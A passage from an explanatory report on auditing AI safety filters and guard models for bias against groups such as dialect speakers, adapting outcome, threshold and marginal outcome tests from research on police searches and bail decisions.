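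Pierson and colleagues also adapted the test to the decision to stop someone. Nobody records the people officers leave alone, so they took each group's share of passers-by from the census. When they halved or doubled the assumed share of white people, the threshold stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white pedestrians and between 0.8% and 1.2% for black pedestrians. An auditor could use this version if a provider kept records only of flagged requests, but would need an outside estimate of each group's share of the traffic.

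In their earlier national study of state patrols, Pierson and colleagues ran the original test on 470,000 searches in nine states. Searches succeeded 28% of the time for both white and black drivers and 22% of the time for Hispanic drivers, so the outcome test suggested bias only against Hispanic drivers. The threshold test estimated average thresholds of 20% for white drivers, 16% for black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers. Under the model, a few high-risk drivers explain the relatively high hit rate for black drivers, as in Raleigh.

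### More unknowns than observations

All of these studies compared at least three groups. This matters because with only two groups, the model has more quantities to estimate than there are observed rates. With *k* groups in *m* departments, the auditor observes 2*km* rates, while the model has *km* thresholds and 2(*k* + *m* − 1) terms that describe the risk curves.

| Groups | Departments | Unknowns | Observed rates |
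|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 606 | 800 |
| 3 | 5 | 29 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 | 22 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 402 | 400 |

With two groups, there are always two more unknowns than rates, however many departments take part. The missing information has to come from the priors, and collecting more data doesn't solve this. This is a serious problem for audits of filters, because the obvious comparison is between two groups, such as writers of standard English and writers of one dialect.

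Two rates per group may not be enough to determine the evidence standard, as the running example shows. A filter flags 4.5% of group A's requests with a hit rate of 40%, and 10% of group B's with a hit rate of 50%. If each group's risks follow the bell-curve model, every row below reproduces its group's flag rate and hit rate exactly.

| Group | Assumed base rate | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
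| A | 2.0% | 5% |
| A | 2.5% | 12% |
| A | 4.0% | 20% |
| B | 5.2% | 4% |
| B | 5.7% | 10% |
| B | 8.0% | 23% |

An auditor who assumes base rates of 2.5% for group A and 5.2% for group B will conclude that the filter applies a much lower threshold to group B (12% for A, 4% for B). One who assumes 2% and 8% will conclude the opposite (5% for A, 23% for B). The true base rates in the example are about 2.5% and 5.7%, and with those the model gives thresholds of 12% and 10%, close to the single 10% threshold that the filter uses.

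The best remedy is therefore to measure the base rates. A provider can do this by reviewing a random sample of all its requests, flagged or not, whereas police can't search drivers at random to find out how many carry contraband. In *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, a study of disability insurance, Low and Pistaferri (2025) also stress the importance of independent data on who really belongs in which category.

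A provider that relies on priors would at least have to change the ones used for North Carolina, under which plausible base rates and thresholds range from 2% to 98%. If one request in 1,000 is misuse, the true base rate is 0.1%, far below that range, and the prior will pull the estimate upward.

Even with three or more groups, the model has no more unknowns than observed quantities only because it assumes a particular shape for the risk curves and a constant gap between groups. If either assumption is wrong, the estimated thresholds can be wrong even if the model fits the data well.

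### What could replace police departments

An auditor must divide a filter's traffic into units that serve as departments. The ratio between the groups' odds of misuse must be the same in every unit, and so must the ratio between their risk concentrations.

A provider might compare its **products**, such as its chat app, coding tool and developer platform. But different members of a group may choose different products. If a group's professional programmers use the coding tool and its teenagers use the chat app, its odds of misuse relative to other groups will probably differ between the two. Many providers also have too few products, since comparing three groups requires at least five units.

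**Languages** provide more units, and they could work for groups such as age bands or religions, whose members write in many languages. They can't help to compare dialects, because a dialect such as African American English belongs to only one language. They also make the assumption about concentration less plausible. A classifier that reads Hindi badly may have more trouble telling apart the requests of young people, who use more slang, than those of older people.

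**Policy categories** such as weapons, fraud and hacking have a clear advantage, because providers have good reason to apply different thresholds to different harms and the model allows for that. But the model also assumes that the gap in misuse between groups is constant across categories, which is much less believable here. A group that includes a spam operation will have high odds of misuse for fraud and ordinary odds for weapons. A group with many security researchers may be harder to judge on hacking than on anything else.

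**Periods** fit the constant-gap assumption best, because mostly the same people use a product from one month to the next. But if nothing changes between months, the rates barely change either, and each new month gives the auditor almost no new information. Pierson and colleagues found a related limit in their model of stop decisions, which can't produce an answer if the groups are months instead of races, because the months hardly differ.

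A known change on a known date is more useful. Pierson and colleagues compared searches before and after Colorado and Washington legalized marijuana. They let each race's risks and threshold shift after the change, but required the shift to follow the same pattern in every county. Even with two groups, the second period then adds more observed rates than unknowns. With five units, it raises the number of observed rates from 20 to 40 and the number of unknowns only from 22 to 28.

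Providers create such dates whenever they move a cut-off. The auditor has to assume that the change affected a group in the same way in every product. This is plausible if the provider changed only the cut-off. It is much less plausible if the provider also retrained the classifier, which may now classify a dialect more accurately in casual chat than in code.

An auditor could also assume that a filter with a single cut-off applies one threshold to each group across all products. The same assumption would make little sense for 100 separate police departments. With two groups and five products, assuming one threshold per group leaves 14 unknowns to estimate from 20 rates. The assumption fails if the same score corresponds to a different risk in different products.

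### The robust outcome test

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) object that the threshold test, which Goel helped to develop, gives answers that depend on the exact form of the model and can't be determined from the data alone. Their robust outcome test combines the two older tests and doesn't estimate thresholds. It finds discrimination against a group only if officers search that group more often and those searches find contraband less often. If the two comparisons point to different groups, the result is inconclusive.

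Here is the test on three versions of the running example. Group A's threshold is always 10%.

| Rule for group B | Group A: flag rate / hit rate | Group B: flag rate / hit rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag from 10% risk | 4.5% / 40% | 10% / 50% | Inconclusive |
| Flag from 5% risk | 4.5% / 40% | 16% / 33% | Lower threshold for B |
| Flag from 10%, plus half the requests with 5% risk | 4.5% / 40% | 13% / 39.6% | Lower threshold for B, barely |

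When the filter uses one threshold for everyone, the two comparisons give conflicting results, so the robust test is inconclusive. If the filter instead flags group B at a risk of 5% or more, group B receives 160 flags, 53 of them correct. Both comparisons then correctly indicate that group B is flagged on weaker evidence.

The third row shows that the test can miss discrimination. Group B's base rate is more than twice group A's, so its flags start out more accurate, and the filter has to wrongly flag many requests before group B's hit rate drops below 40%. It could wrongly flag 28 of the 60 group B requests that have a 5% risk and still get an inconclusive result. Gaebler and Goel warn that their test detects only severe discrimination when base rates differ a lot, so an inconclusive result doesn't show that a filter is fair.

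### The condition and the proof

The test is reliable if the groups' risks satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. This means that group B's share of the requests at risk level *r*, Pr(*G* = B | *R* = *r*), either keeps rising or keeps falling as *r* increases. The running example meets this condition because group B sends 48% of the requests with a 0.5% risk, 60% of those with a 5% risk, 63% of those with a 20% risk and 77% of those with an 80% risk.

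When the condition holds, one group is riskier than the other in two senses. A larger share of its requests lies above any given threshold, and those requests have a higher average risk than the other group's requests above the same threshold.

The proof assumes that group B does not face a lower threshold than group A, then checks whether both comparisons could still suggest that it does.

- If B is the less risky group, then at equal thresholds the filter would flag it no more often than A. Raising B's threshold can only reduce its flags further. So the benchmark test can't point to B.
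- If B is the riskier group, then at equal thresholds its flags would be right at least as often as A's. Raising B's threshold can only increase its hit rate. So the outcome test can't point to B.

At least one comparison must therefore fail to point to B. If both comparisons point to B, B's threshold must be lower. The auditor doesn't need to know which group is riskier, and the proof doesn't require a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

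Real decisions rarely follow a sharp threshold. In *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel prove a more general version in which the chance of a search rises smoothly with risk. This version requires decision-makers to be about equally sensitive to risk in both groups.

### Simulations and California police stops

Gaebler and Goel tested whether the condition holds in practice by estimating risks in four settings: loan defaults, reoffending by people awaiting trial, weapons on pedestrians stopped in New York, and law students' bar exam results. In all four, it held approximately but not exactly. The estimates are rough because the researchers could see only part of what the decision-makers saw, and some outcomes were missing. For example, they knew whether people repaid a loan only if those people had received one.

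They then tested how much these violations matter by using the estimated risks to simulate decisions under many pairs of thresholds, so they knew which group, if any, faced the stricter standard. When the robust test found discrimination, it almost always identified the right group, and when the thresholds were equal, it was almost always inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test often found discrimination where there was none, or identified the favoured group as the one discriminated against. The robust test was inconclusive most often for the bar exam, where base rates differed most.

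Finally, they applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. The sample excluded stops based on warrants or parole, voluntary encounters, stops at schools, and agencies with fewer than 1,000 stops of black, Hispanic or white people. With the robust test, they found discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive.

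The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research, and treat it as evidence against the ordinary test. The argument is somewhat circular, because much of that research itself used benchmark and outcome tests. The simulations are better evidence because the right answer was known. Gaebler and Goel also couldn't check their condition on the California data, because officers record many details of a stop only if they search someone.

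An auditor also has to allow for chance. Gaebler and Goel suggest testing the gap in decision rates and the gap in hit rates separately and reporting the larger of the two p-values. In the version of the running example where the filter flags group B at a risk of 5% or higher, the gap in flag rates is far too large to be due to chance. But the hit rates, 18 out of 45 and 53 out of 160, could easily differ by chance (p = 0.2). If the rates stayed the same, the auditor would need about 800 reviewed flags, nearly four times as many, for the gap in hit rates to be significant at the usual 5% level.

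### When a filter reads one dialect badly

Gaebler and Goel expect their condition to hold when it's about equally hard to judge members of both groups. That is doubtful for dialects. Suppose a filter judges requests accurately in standard English but poorly in a dialect. It will assign similar, middling risk estimates to many harmless and harmful requests in the dialect because it can't tell them apart. As estimated risk increases, the dialect's share of requests then rises toward the middle of the scale and falls near the top.

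In the bell-curve model, suppose 5% of requests are misuse in both standard English and the dialect, and the filter flags every request with a risk of at least 10%. The filter ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one 98% of the time in standard English (*δ* = 3) and 86% of the time in the dialect (*δ* = 1.5). It then flags 8.3% of standard English requests, with a hit rate of 54%, and 13.1% of dialect requests, with a hit rate of 23%. The robust outcome test would indicate that dialect speakers face a lower threshold, although the threshold is the same for both groups. If the filter were even less accurate in the dialect (*δ* = 0.5), few dialect requests would reach a 10% risk, their flag rate would fall to 4.4%, and the test would be inconclusive.

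*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives a similar example from lending. A bank approves everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, but it can judge one group more easily than the other. It approves 38% of that group, of whom 67% repay, and 50% of the other, of whom 62% repay. The test wrongly indicates a double standard.

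Kim and colleagues' audit of dialects suggests that such differences exist. If the scores that the small classifier NSFW-T gives to toxic and benign prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, its error rates imply that it ranks a toxic prompt above a benign one about 87% of the time in standard English and 88% in African American English, but only 73% in Chicano English. The condition is plausible for comparing standard and African American English on that filter, but much less plausible for Chicano English. Part of the drop may come from the rewriting of the prompts, since there was only weak evidence that the benign Chicano English prompts kept their meaning.

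Dialect speakers can still have a valid complaint when the verdict is false in this way. The filter in the bell-curve example flags 10.6% of their harmless requests, compared with 4.0% of those in standard English. Gaebler and Goel point out that when the condition fails, decision-makers may be ignoring important information, as American lenders did when they refused loans to whole neighbourhoods without assessing individual applicants. A provider that trains its filter on too little dialect has a similar problem, even if it never meant to exclude anyone.

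The remedy depends on the cause, though. If a classifier overestimates the risk of messages in a dialect, it in effect applies a lower threshold to the dialect's speakers, and correcting the scores would fix the problem. If the scores are right on average but don't separate harmful messages from harmless ones well enough, that correction wouldn't help, and the filter needs better training on the dialect.

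A provider with access to the scores can tell these cases apart directly. Before relying on the robust outcome test, an outsider can partly tell them apart by sending matched sets of harmful and harmless prompts in both dialects, as Kim and colleagues did, and checking whether the filter separates harmful from harmless about equally well in each.

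## Examining the cases at the cut-off

The threshold test and the robust outcome test both make up for a gap in police records, which don't show how suspicious each driver looked to the officer. But a safety classifier gives every request a score. A provider that stores the scores can have people review the requests that only just reached the cut-off and work out what share of each group's requests were misuse. If the share is much lower for one group, the filter flags that group on weaker evidence. This comparison requires no assumptions about the shape of the risk curves.

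Bakalar and colleagues set out this method at Facebook in 2021, using the automatic removal of bullying posts as their example.

### What the cut-off implies about costs

A classifier's cut-off is a score, such as 0.8, and a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of misuse. Bakalar and colleagues therefore distinguish the cut-off from the **implied threshold**, the actual share of violations among cases that score exactly at the cut-off. If *S* is the score and *k* the cut-off, the implied threshold for a group is

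Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *k*, *G*).

The two numbers agree only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the requests that score 0.8 are misuse. Guard models, which are language models trained to screen requests and replies, are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. On users' requests, even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average.

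As noted earlier, the best threshold is 1/(1 + *c*) if a missed misuse is *c* times as bad as a false flag. This threshold doesn't depend on a group's base rate. In Bakalar and colleagues' medical example, 26% of female patients and 22% of male patients have a cancer. Missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy person, so the doctor should treat patients of either sex if their risk is above 20%.

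The formula also works in reverse. An auditor who has measured a group's implied threshold, *p*, can calculate the cost ratio that would justify the filter's decisions:

*c* = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose 10% of group A's requests at the cut-off are misuse, and 2% of group B's are. For each misuse it stops at the cut-off, the filter blocks 9 innocent requests from group A (0.90/0.10) and 49 from group B (0.98/0.02). The cut-off would be right for group A if missing a misuse were 9 times as bad as blocking an innocent request, but for group B it would have to be 49 times as bad.

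Bakalar and colleagues accept unequal thresholds if errors do more harm in one group, such as when a cancer is more aggressive in women, but they want people to make that choice openly, as a matter of policy. To justify unequal thresholds in a safety filter, a provider would have to argue that a phishing email does more harm when a dialect speaker asks for it, or that a false flag bothers that speaker less. It is much more likely that the classifier overestimates the risk of group B's requests and nobody has noticed.

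### Estimating misuse at the cut-off

Few requests score exactly 0.8, so the auditor has to use requests that score close to it. The average share of misuse in a window around the cut-off is usually lower than the share at the cut-off. Most traffic is harmless and gets low scores, so the lower end of the window contains more requests than the upper end. The table shows invented data for two groups that both have an implied threshold of 10%.

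| Score | Share that is misuse | Group A: requests | Group B: requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 6% | 600 | 800 |
| 0.80 (cut-off) | 10% | 300 | 150 |
| 0.88 | 14% | 100 | 50 |
| **Simple average** | | **8%** | **7%** |
| **Fitted line at the cut-off** | | **10%** | **10%** |

The simple average is too low for both groups, and lower for group B because more of its requests are at the bottom of the window. The groups therefore appear to have different thresholds when they don't, which is the same infra-marginality problem on a smaller scale.

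Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the reviewed cases in the window:

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁(*S* − *k*) + error.

The intercept *β*₀ is the estimated share of violations at the cut-off itself. Cases near the cut-off count for more. If the window extends a distance *d* on each side, each case has the weight

[1 − (|*S* − *k*|/*d*)³]³.

A case at the cut-off has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge of the window has 0.67, and one at the edge has 0. The auditor fits a separate line for each group and tests whether the intercepts differ by more than chance would explain. Because the window covers both sides of the cut-off, the provider has to review some requests that the filter let through as well as some that it flagged.

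The provider should repeat the measurement, because the same score can mean different things in different traffic. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set cut-offs for seven models so that they would wrongly flag at most 5% of safe items in one dataset. With these cut-offs, the average false positive rate was 5% to 6% on new items from that dataset and 17% to 20% on a different dataset, depending on the scoring method. *UniGuard* (2026) found a similar problem with a guard that passes uncertain cases to a human or a stronger model. The researchers set its confidence threshold so that it would decide about 80% of cases alone, but it decided only 34% to 42% on three new benchmarks unless they had also trained it to give calibrated scores.

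The meaning of a score can also depend on who wrote the text. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 people from communities that have reclaimed a slur whether they would report tweets containing it. For two of the three slurs, scores from the moderation service Perspective matched their answers better when they imagined the author as someone outside the community rather than a member of it. The study is small and the participants often disagreed, but it suggests that Perspective's scores don't account for friendly uses of these words within a group.

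### LinkedIn's method

DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, a team that included LinkedIn staff, test whether a score has the same meaning for two groups across its whole range. **Predictive parity** requires that

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, A) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, B)

for every score *s*. A filter that meets this condition has equal implied thresholds, because the cut-off is one of those scores. The reverse isn't true, but if the groups match at the cut-off, correcting the other scores won't change any decisions, provided that misuse becomes more common as scores rise. DiCiccio and colleagues add a condition to rule out an empty pass. If a lender's model gave every man a score below 0.5 and every woman a score above it, no score would occur in both groups, and the equation could never fail.

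DiCiccio and colleagues estimate the share of positive outcomes at each score with a weighted average that gives nearby cases more weight. The estimate is still skewed toward the side of the window with more cases, though less than a simple average would be. Facebook's fitted line corrects for the slope. If the provider has reviewed only flagged requests, DiCiccio and colleagues average only the cases above the cut-off. Unless the window is very narrow, this makes the estimate too high. In the table above, it would give 11% instead of 10%.

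Their main contribution concerns people who appear in the data many times. In a simulation, they gave two groups 50,000 observations each, then added 10,000 observations from only ten people to one group. When they treated all observations as independent, the added ones reversed the comparison between the groups. When they averaged within each person first, the original pattern returned. Filter data could have the same problem, because a persistent misuser may send a thousand versions of one request. If most of those versions score near the cut-off, a single account could make a whole group's requests look riskier than they are.

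Averaging by person shows how the filter treats a typical user. A provider that wants to minimize total harm might instead count every request equally, since each successful misuse does damage no matter who is responsible. Either way, the significance test has to account for repeated requests from the same person.

To correct a gap, DiCiccio and colleagues either recalibrate each group's scores or give each group its own cut-off, and the two remedies are equivalent. If group B's requests reach a 10% rate of misuse only at a score of 0.9, setting group B's cut-off at 0.9 applies the same standard of evidence to both groups. The provider can work out this cut-off from reviewed flags because it is higher than the current one. Lowering group A's cut-off instead would require knowing how much misuse lies below the current one.

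Both remedies require the system to know the user's group when a request arrives, and a provider may be unable or unwilling to arrange this. Bakalar and colleagues prefer to look for the cause, such as too little training data or a badly chosen target. When the group is defined by dialect, this seems the better approach when it works, because training a classifier on more text in the dialect can improve it without labelling users by group.

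### Finding borderline cases without a score

Economists have ways to find borderline cases when nobody has recorded a score. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, studied judges in Miami and Philadelphia who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Courts there assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 800, and police later rearrest 240 of them. The stricter judge releases 700, and police rearrest 180. The 100 additional releases account for 60 additional rearrests, so the rearrest rate for these borderline defendants is 60%, compared with 30% for everyone the lenient judge releases. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the stricter judge would.

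Arnold and colleagues estimated such rates separately by race. Police were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to rearrest borderline white defendants than borderline black ones. Since release is a benefit, this suggests judges required black defendants to be safer before releasing them. Comparing average outcomes would, if anything, have suggested bias against white defendants. The researchers also ran Knowles and colleagues' test and Anwar and Fang's test on the same data and found no bias with either.

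A provider could apply this method to human reviewers who receive flagged requests at random. If one reviewer upholds more flags than another, an expert panel can check how many of the additional flags were correct in each user group. Unlike Anwar and Fang's comparison, this could reveal a bias that all the reviewers share.

Another method predicts the decision from recorded facts. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) describes a version by Grau and Vergara, who estimate each defendant's probability of release and treat the released defendants with the lowest probabilities as borderline. This assumes that a recorded fact affects the decision in the same way whatever the unrecorded facts are. A provider that had lost its scores could train a model to predict flags, then review the flagged requests with the lowest predicted probabilities of being flagged.

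In peer review, scores alone don't settle the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) applied Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test to the papers whose average reviewer scores were closest to the acceptance line. The extra test was necessary because the person deciding also reads the paper, the full reviews and the authors' reply, so two papers with equal scores may not be equally good. A provider whose staff can overrule the classifier needs the extra test for the same reason.

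### Criticisms of marginal outcome tests

Economists call comparisons of borderline cases marginal outcome tests. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that the bail version can find bias where there is none and miss bias that exists. The problem arises when judges weigh anything besides the risk of misconduct. Suppose an unbiased judge accepts a 50% risk for defendants with young children and a 30% risk for everyone else. If a larger share of borderline white defendants than of borderline black defendants have young children, the white defendants will have a higher rearrest rate, and the test will wrongly indicate bias against black defendants. The paper also shows that such considerations can invalidate the test even if they are unrelated to race.

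The test is valid if a judge's threshold depends only on the defendant's race. In that case, the rearrest rate for borderline defendants should keep rising as judges become more lenient, but Canay and colleagues note that Arnold and colleagues' estimates don't appear to follow this pattern.

A classifier with one cut-off for one kind of harm meets this condition by design. A filter that covers several kinds of harm may not, because a provider can reasonably flag weapons requests at a 1% risk of misuse and fraud requests at 20%. Suppose weapons requests make up 80% of group A's borderline cases and 20% of group B's, and the rest concern fraud. When the two kinds of request are pooled, the share of misuse at the cut-off is 4.8% for group A and 16.2% for group B, although both groups face identical rules. Auditors should therefore estimate the implied threshold separately for each kind of harm.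 If the provider applies a lower cut-off to accounts with past warnings, auditors should also estimate the threshold for those accounts separately.

*Outcome Tests for Policies* (Lee, Pai and Vohra, 2021) raises a different objection, which it applies to algorithms as well as to police. If people know the rule and adapt to it, a stricter threshold also deters misconduct. An unprejudiced decision-maker may then set a stricter threshold for the group that responds more to deterrence, so borderline outcomes will differ between the groups. A correct test would need an estimate of how much each group's behaviour changes with the threshold.

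This objection is weak for most filters, because flags probably deter little misuse. Account bans more plausibly deter it, but a provider would still have to defend banning more innocent members of one group on the grounds that its guilty members are easier to deter.

*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* argues that when a decision-maker is supposed to pursue a single goal, unequal borderline outcomes can still show that the decision-maker is not ranking people by an accurate prediction of that goal. An auditor wants to know something similar about a classifier, which should rank requests by risk.

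Equal outcomes in borderline cases are less reassuring, because a decision-maker can use race as an accurate predictor and still pass the test. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attribute about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City to discrimination. Part of that was statistical discrimination, which outcome tests don't detect. A filter could likewise treat a dialect as a sign of misuse, be right on average, and apply the same implied threshold to every group. It would still treat users who write in that dialect differently for the same request, which a paired-prompt test could detect.

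### Too few cases near the cut-off

The method needs enough reviewed cases where the decision could have gone either way. In the running example of the last two sections, no requests had a risk between 5% and 20%. Any threshold in that range would produce the same flags, so we couldn't tell from the data which one the filter used. Overconfident guard models create this problem in practice. Several that Liu, Huang and colleagues tested made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, which leaves few requests in the middle of the scale.

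Lower thresholds require larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 10% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 140 reviewed requests per group right at the cut-off. Detecting a difference between 2% and 1% requires about 2,300 per group. The categories with the gravest harms call for the lowest thresholds, so they need the largest samples. Using a wider range of scores around the cut-off supplies more cases but relies more on the assumption that misuse rises in a straight line with the score.

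### Several classifiers at once

Bakalar and colleagues warn that measuring each model separately may miss problems that arise when models work together. Suppose a provider blocks a request if either of two classifiers flags it. Each group has 1,000 requests near the first classifier's cut-off, of which 100 are misuse, so the implied threshold is 10% for both groups. The second classifier would block 300 of these requests in each group anyway, including 30 cases of misuse in group A and 80 in group B. The first classifier therefore affects the outcome of only the other 700 requests in each group, of which 10% are misuse in group A and about 3% in group B.

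The first classifier's cut-off affects only the other 700 requests in each group. Of these, 70 are misuse in group A (10%) and 20 in group B (2.9%). There are therefore 9 legitimate requests for each misuse request in group A and 34 in group B, although the first classifier looked fair when measured alone. When examining requests near one cut-off, an auditor should therefore include only those that no other part of the system would block.

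If the provider adds several scores together and applies one cut-off to the total, the total is the score to examine. DiCiccio and colleagues show that calibrating each score separately doesn't guarantee a calibrated total, because one score may contain information about another's errors. They solve this by recalibrating each score using all the scores at once.

### Refusals that come without a score

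An LLM-based guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" is easier to audit than a chatbot that declines requests itself, because the provider can see the probability that the model gives to each word. A chatbot usually refuses only in text, which it can word in many ways, so no single word's probability serves as a score.

Repeated sampling might provide a substitute. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at different levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different kinds of response on different attempts. Prompts that a model answered more often tended to get less consistent responses, as one would expect of borderline cases.

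Larsen studied reliability, not fairness, so the following proposal is untested. A provider could take a sample of real requests from each group, rerun each request many times, and use the share of runs refused as its score. It would then review the requests that the model refused about half the time and compare the share that were misuse in each group. If 10% were misuse in one group and 2% in another, the model would be refusing the second group on weaker evidence.

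Twenty attempts give only a rough score. If a model refuses a request half the time, the measured share has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 attempts and 5 with 100. The provider would also have to test with the same settings as its product, because randomness affects the results. In Larsen's tests, responses to 5% to 12% of prompts varied at the lowest randomness setting and 13% to 24% at the highest. Some of that variation came from the model that classified the responses, so someone would need to check its classifications by hand.

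Models that reason before they answer may have too few borderline cases. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had a reasoning guard repeat its reasoning and found that the verdict changed for only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. If chatbots are similarly consistent, nearly every request will have a score close to 0% or 100%. Larsen's prompts were also all harmful, but a fairness test depends just as much on how models respond to innocent requests.

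### What outsiders can measure

Some commercial moderation services return scores, so outsiders can see which texts fall near a chosen cut-off. But they can't measure the implied threshold with their own test set, because the share of misuse near the cut-off depends on how many harmful texts they included. For example, nearly half of the standard English prompts in Kim and colleagues' dialect audit were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

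Hartmann and colleagues avoided cut-offs by measuring how well each service ranks harmful texts above harmless ones for each targeted group. This measure can show that a service is less accurate for one group, but not that it applies a lower threshold to that group.

An outsider can get closer by using Bayes' rule:

odds of misuse at the cut-off = odds of misuse in all traffic × likelihood ratio.

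The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful texts that score near the cut-off divided by the share of harmless texts that score there. It doesn't depend on how many harmful texts the test set contains, but the texts have to resemble real ones. Suppose the ratio is 20 for standard English and 5 for a dialect, and 0.5% of real requests in each are misuse. The implied thresholds are then 9.1% for standard English and 2.5% for the dialect. An outsider can measure the ratios with matched texts, but needs the provider to supply the base rates.

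## Establishing which requests were really misuse

Unlike a police search, a flag doesn't reveal whether the suspicion was right, so hit rates are only as reliable as the people or models that review the flags.

### What counts as a hit

Suppose a user asks for code that exploits a flaw in an old router. The provider's policy may forbid malicious code without defining where testing becomes an attack. The request doesn't show whether the user owns the router. If the filter blocks the request, nobody will learn what the user would have done with the code.

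The same words can also be an attack or a defence, as with reclaimed slurs and replies to hatred that repeat its vocabulary. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give an example with no offensive words. A message asking a 13-year-old to keep some chats secret from their mother may be grooming if an adult stranger sends it, and harmless if an older sibling is planning a surprise present. A reviewer who sees only the message can't tell which it is.

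An auditor therefore has to decide whether a hit is a request that broke the written policy, one whose sender meant harm, or one that would have led to harm. Bakalar and colleagues use the first definition, which reviewers can apply most consistently. However, it hides any unfairness in the policy itself. If a policy bans all questions about toxins, every flagged question about toxins from a toxicology student is a hit, even if no student meant harm. It would help if reviewers also judged whether each request probably had a harmless purpose. These judgments will be less certain, but if two groups differ only on them, the policy is a more likely cause than the classifier.

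Past enforcement records are a poor substitute for review because they depend on whose accounts the provider chose to examine. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the same problem in criminal justice, where researchers test predictions of reoffending against rearrests. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, but police arrest black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. A tool could therefore predict arrests equally well for both groups and still be unfair as a predictor of crime.

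### Reviewers' bias against dialects

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets, labelled by crowdworkers, that were widely used to train hate-speech classifiers. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). This could partly reflect how the tweets were chosen, since those in the first collection were found by searching for terms from a database of hate speech.

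A classifier trained on the first collection labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Both figures rely on the workers' labels to determine which tweets were inoffensive. If a worker wrongly labelled a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier did too, the classifier was counted as correct, so the real gap may have been larger.

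The researchers then ran an experiment on the labelling itself. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" about tweets in African American English.

| What workers knew | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
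|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in every condition, so some labels must have depended on what the workers knew about the speaker. The correct labels are less clear, because workers who were thinking about race may have given lenient answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Three quarters of the workers were white. A provider could still tell its reviewers the likely dialect of a message, but it should check that they don't start to miss real misuse.

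Reviewers' judgments also vary with their attitudes. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and the more conservative raters tended to consider African American English more toxic.

Newer work has looked for the same bias in reward models, which developers train to imitate human preferences and then use to train chatbots. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 reward models ranked pairs of replies as people had. When software rewrote the texts in African American English, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 models. Some errors were too lenient. For a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model ranked the refusal higher when the text was in standard English, but ranked the reply that revealed the PIN higher when it was in African American English.

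Whether reward models score the dialect lower in general is less certain. All 17 scored standard English higher when software had written the dialect versions. When people had written the text, 11 of the 17 tended to score the dialect higher, although they scored that text without any prompt.

### How wrong labels hide discrimination

Two versions of the earlier running example show how biased reviewers can distort an audit. In both, the filter flags group A's requests when their risk is at least 10%, and 18 of those 45 flags are correct, a hit rate of 40%. Group B has the higher flag rate in both versions. The reviewers judge group A perfectly and make mistakes only about group B.

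| Rule for group B | Reviewers' mistakes about group B | Measured hit rate for B | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag from 5% risk | None | 53/160 = 33% | Lower threshold for B (correct) |
| Flag from 5% risk | Confirm 15% of innocent flags | 69/160 = 43% | Inconclusive |
| Flag from 10% risk | None | 50/100 = 50% | Inconclusive (correct) |
| Flag from 10% risk | Miss 30% of misuse | 35/100 = 35% | Lower threshold for B (wrong) |

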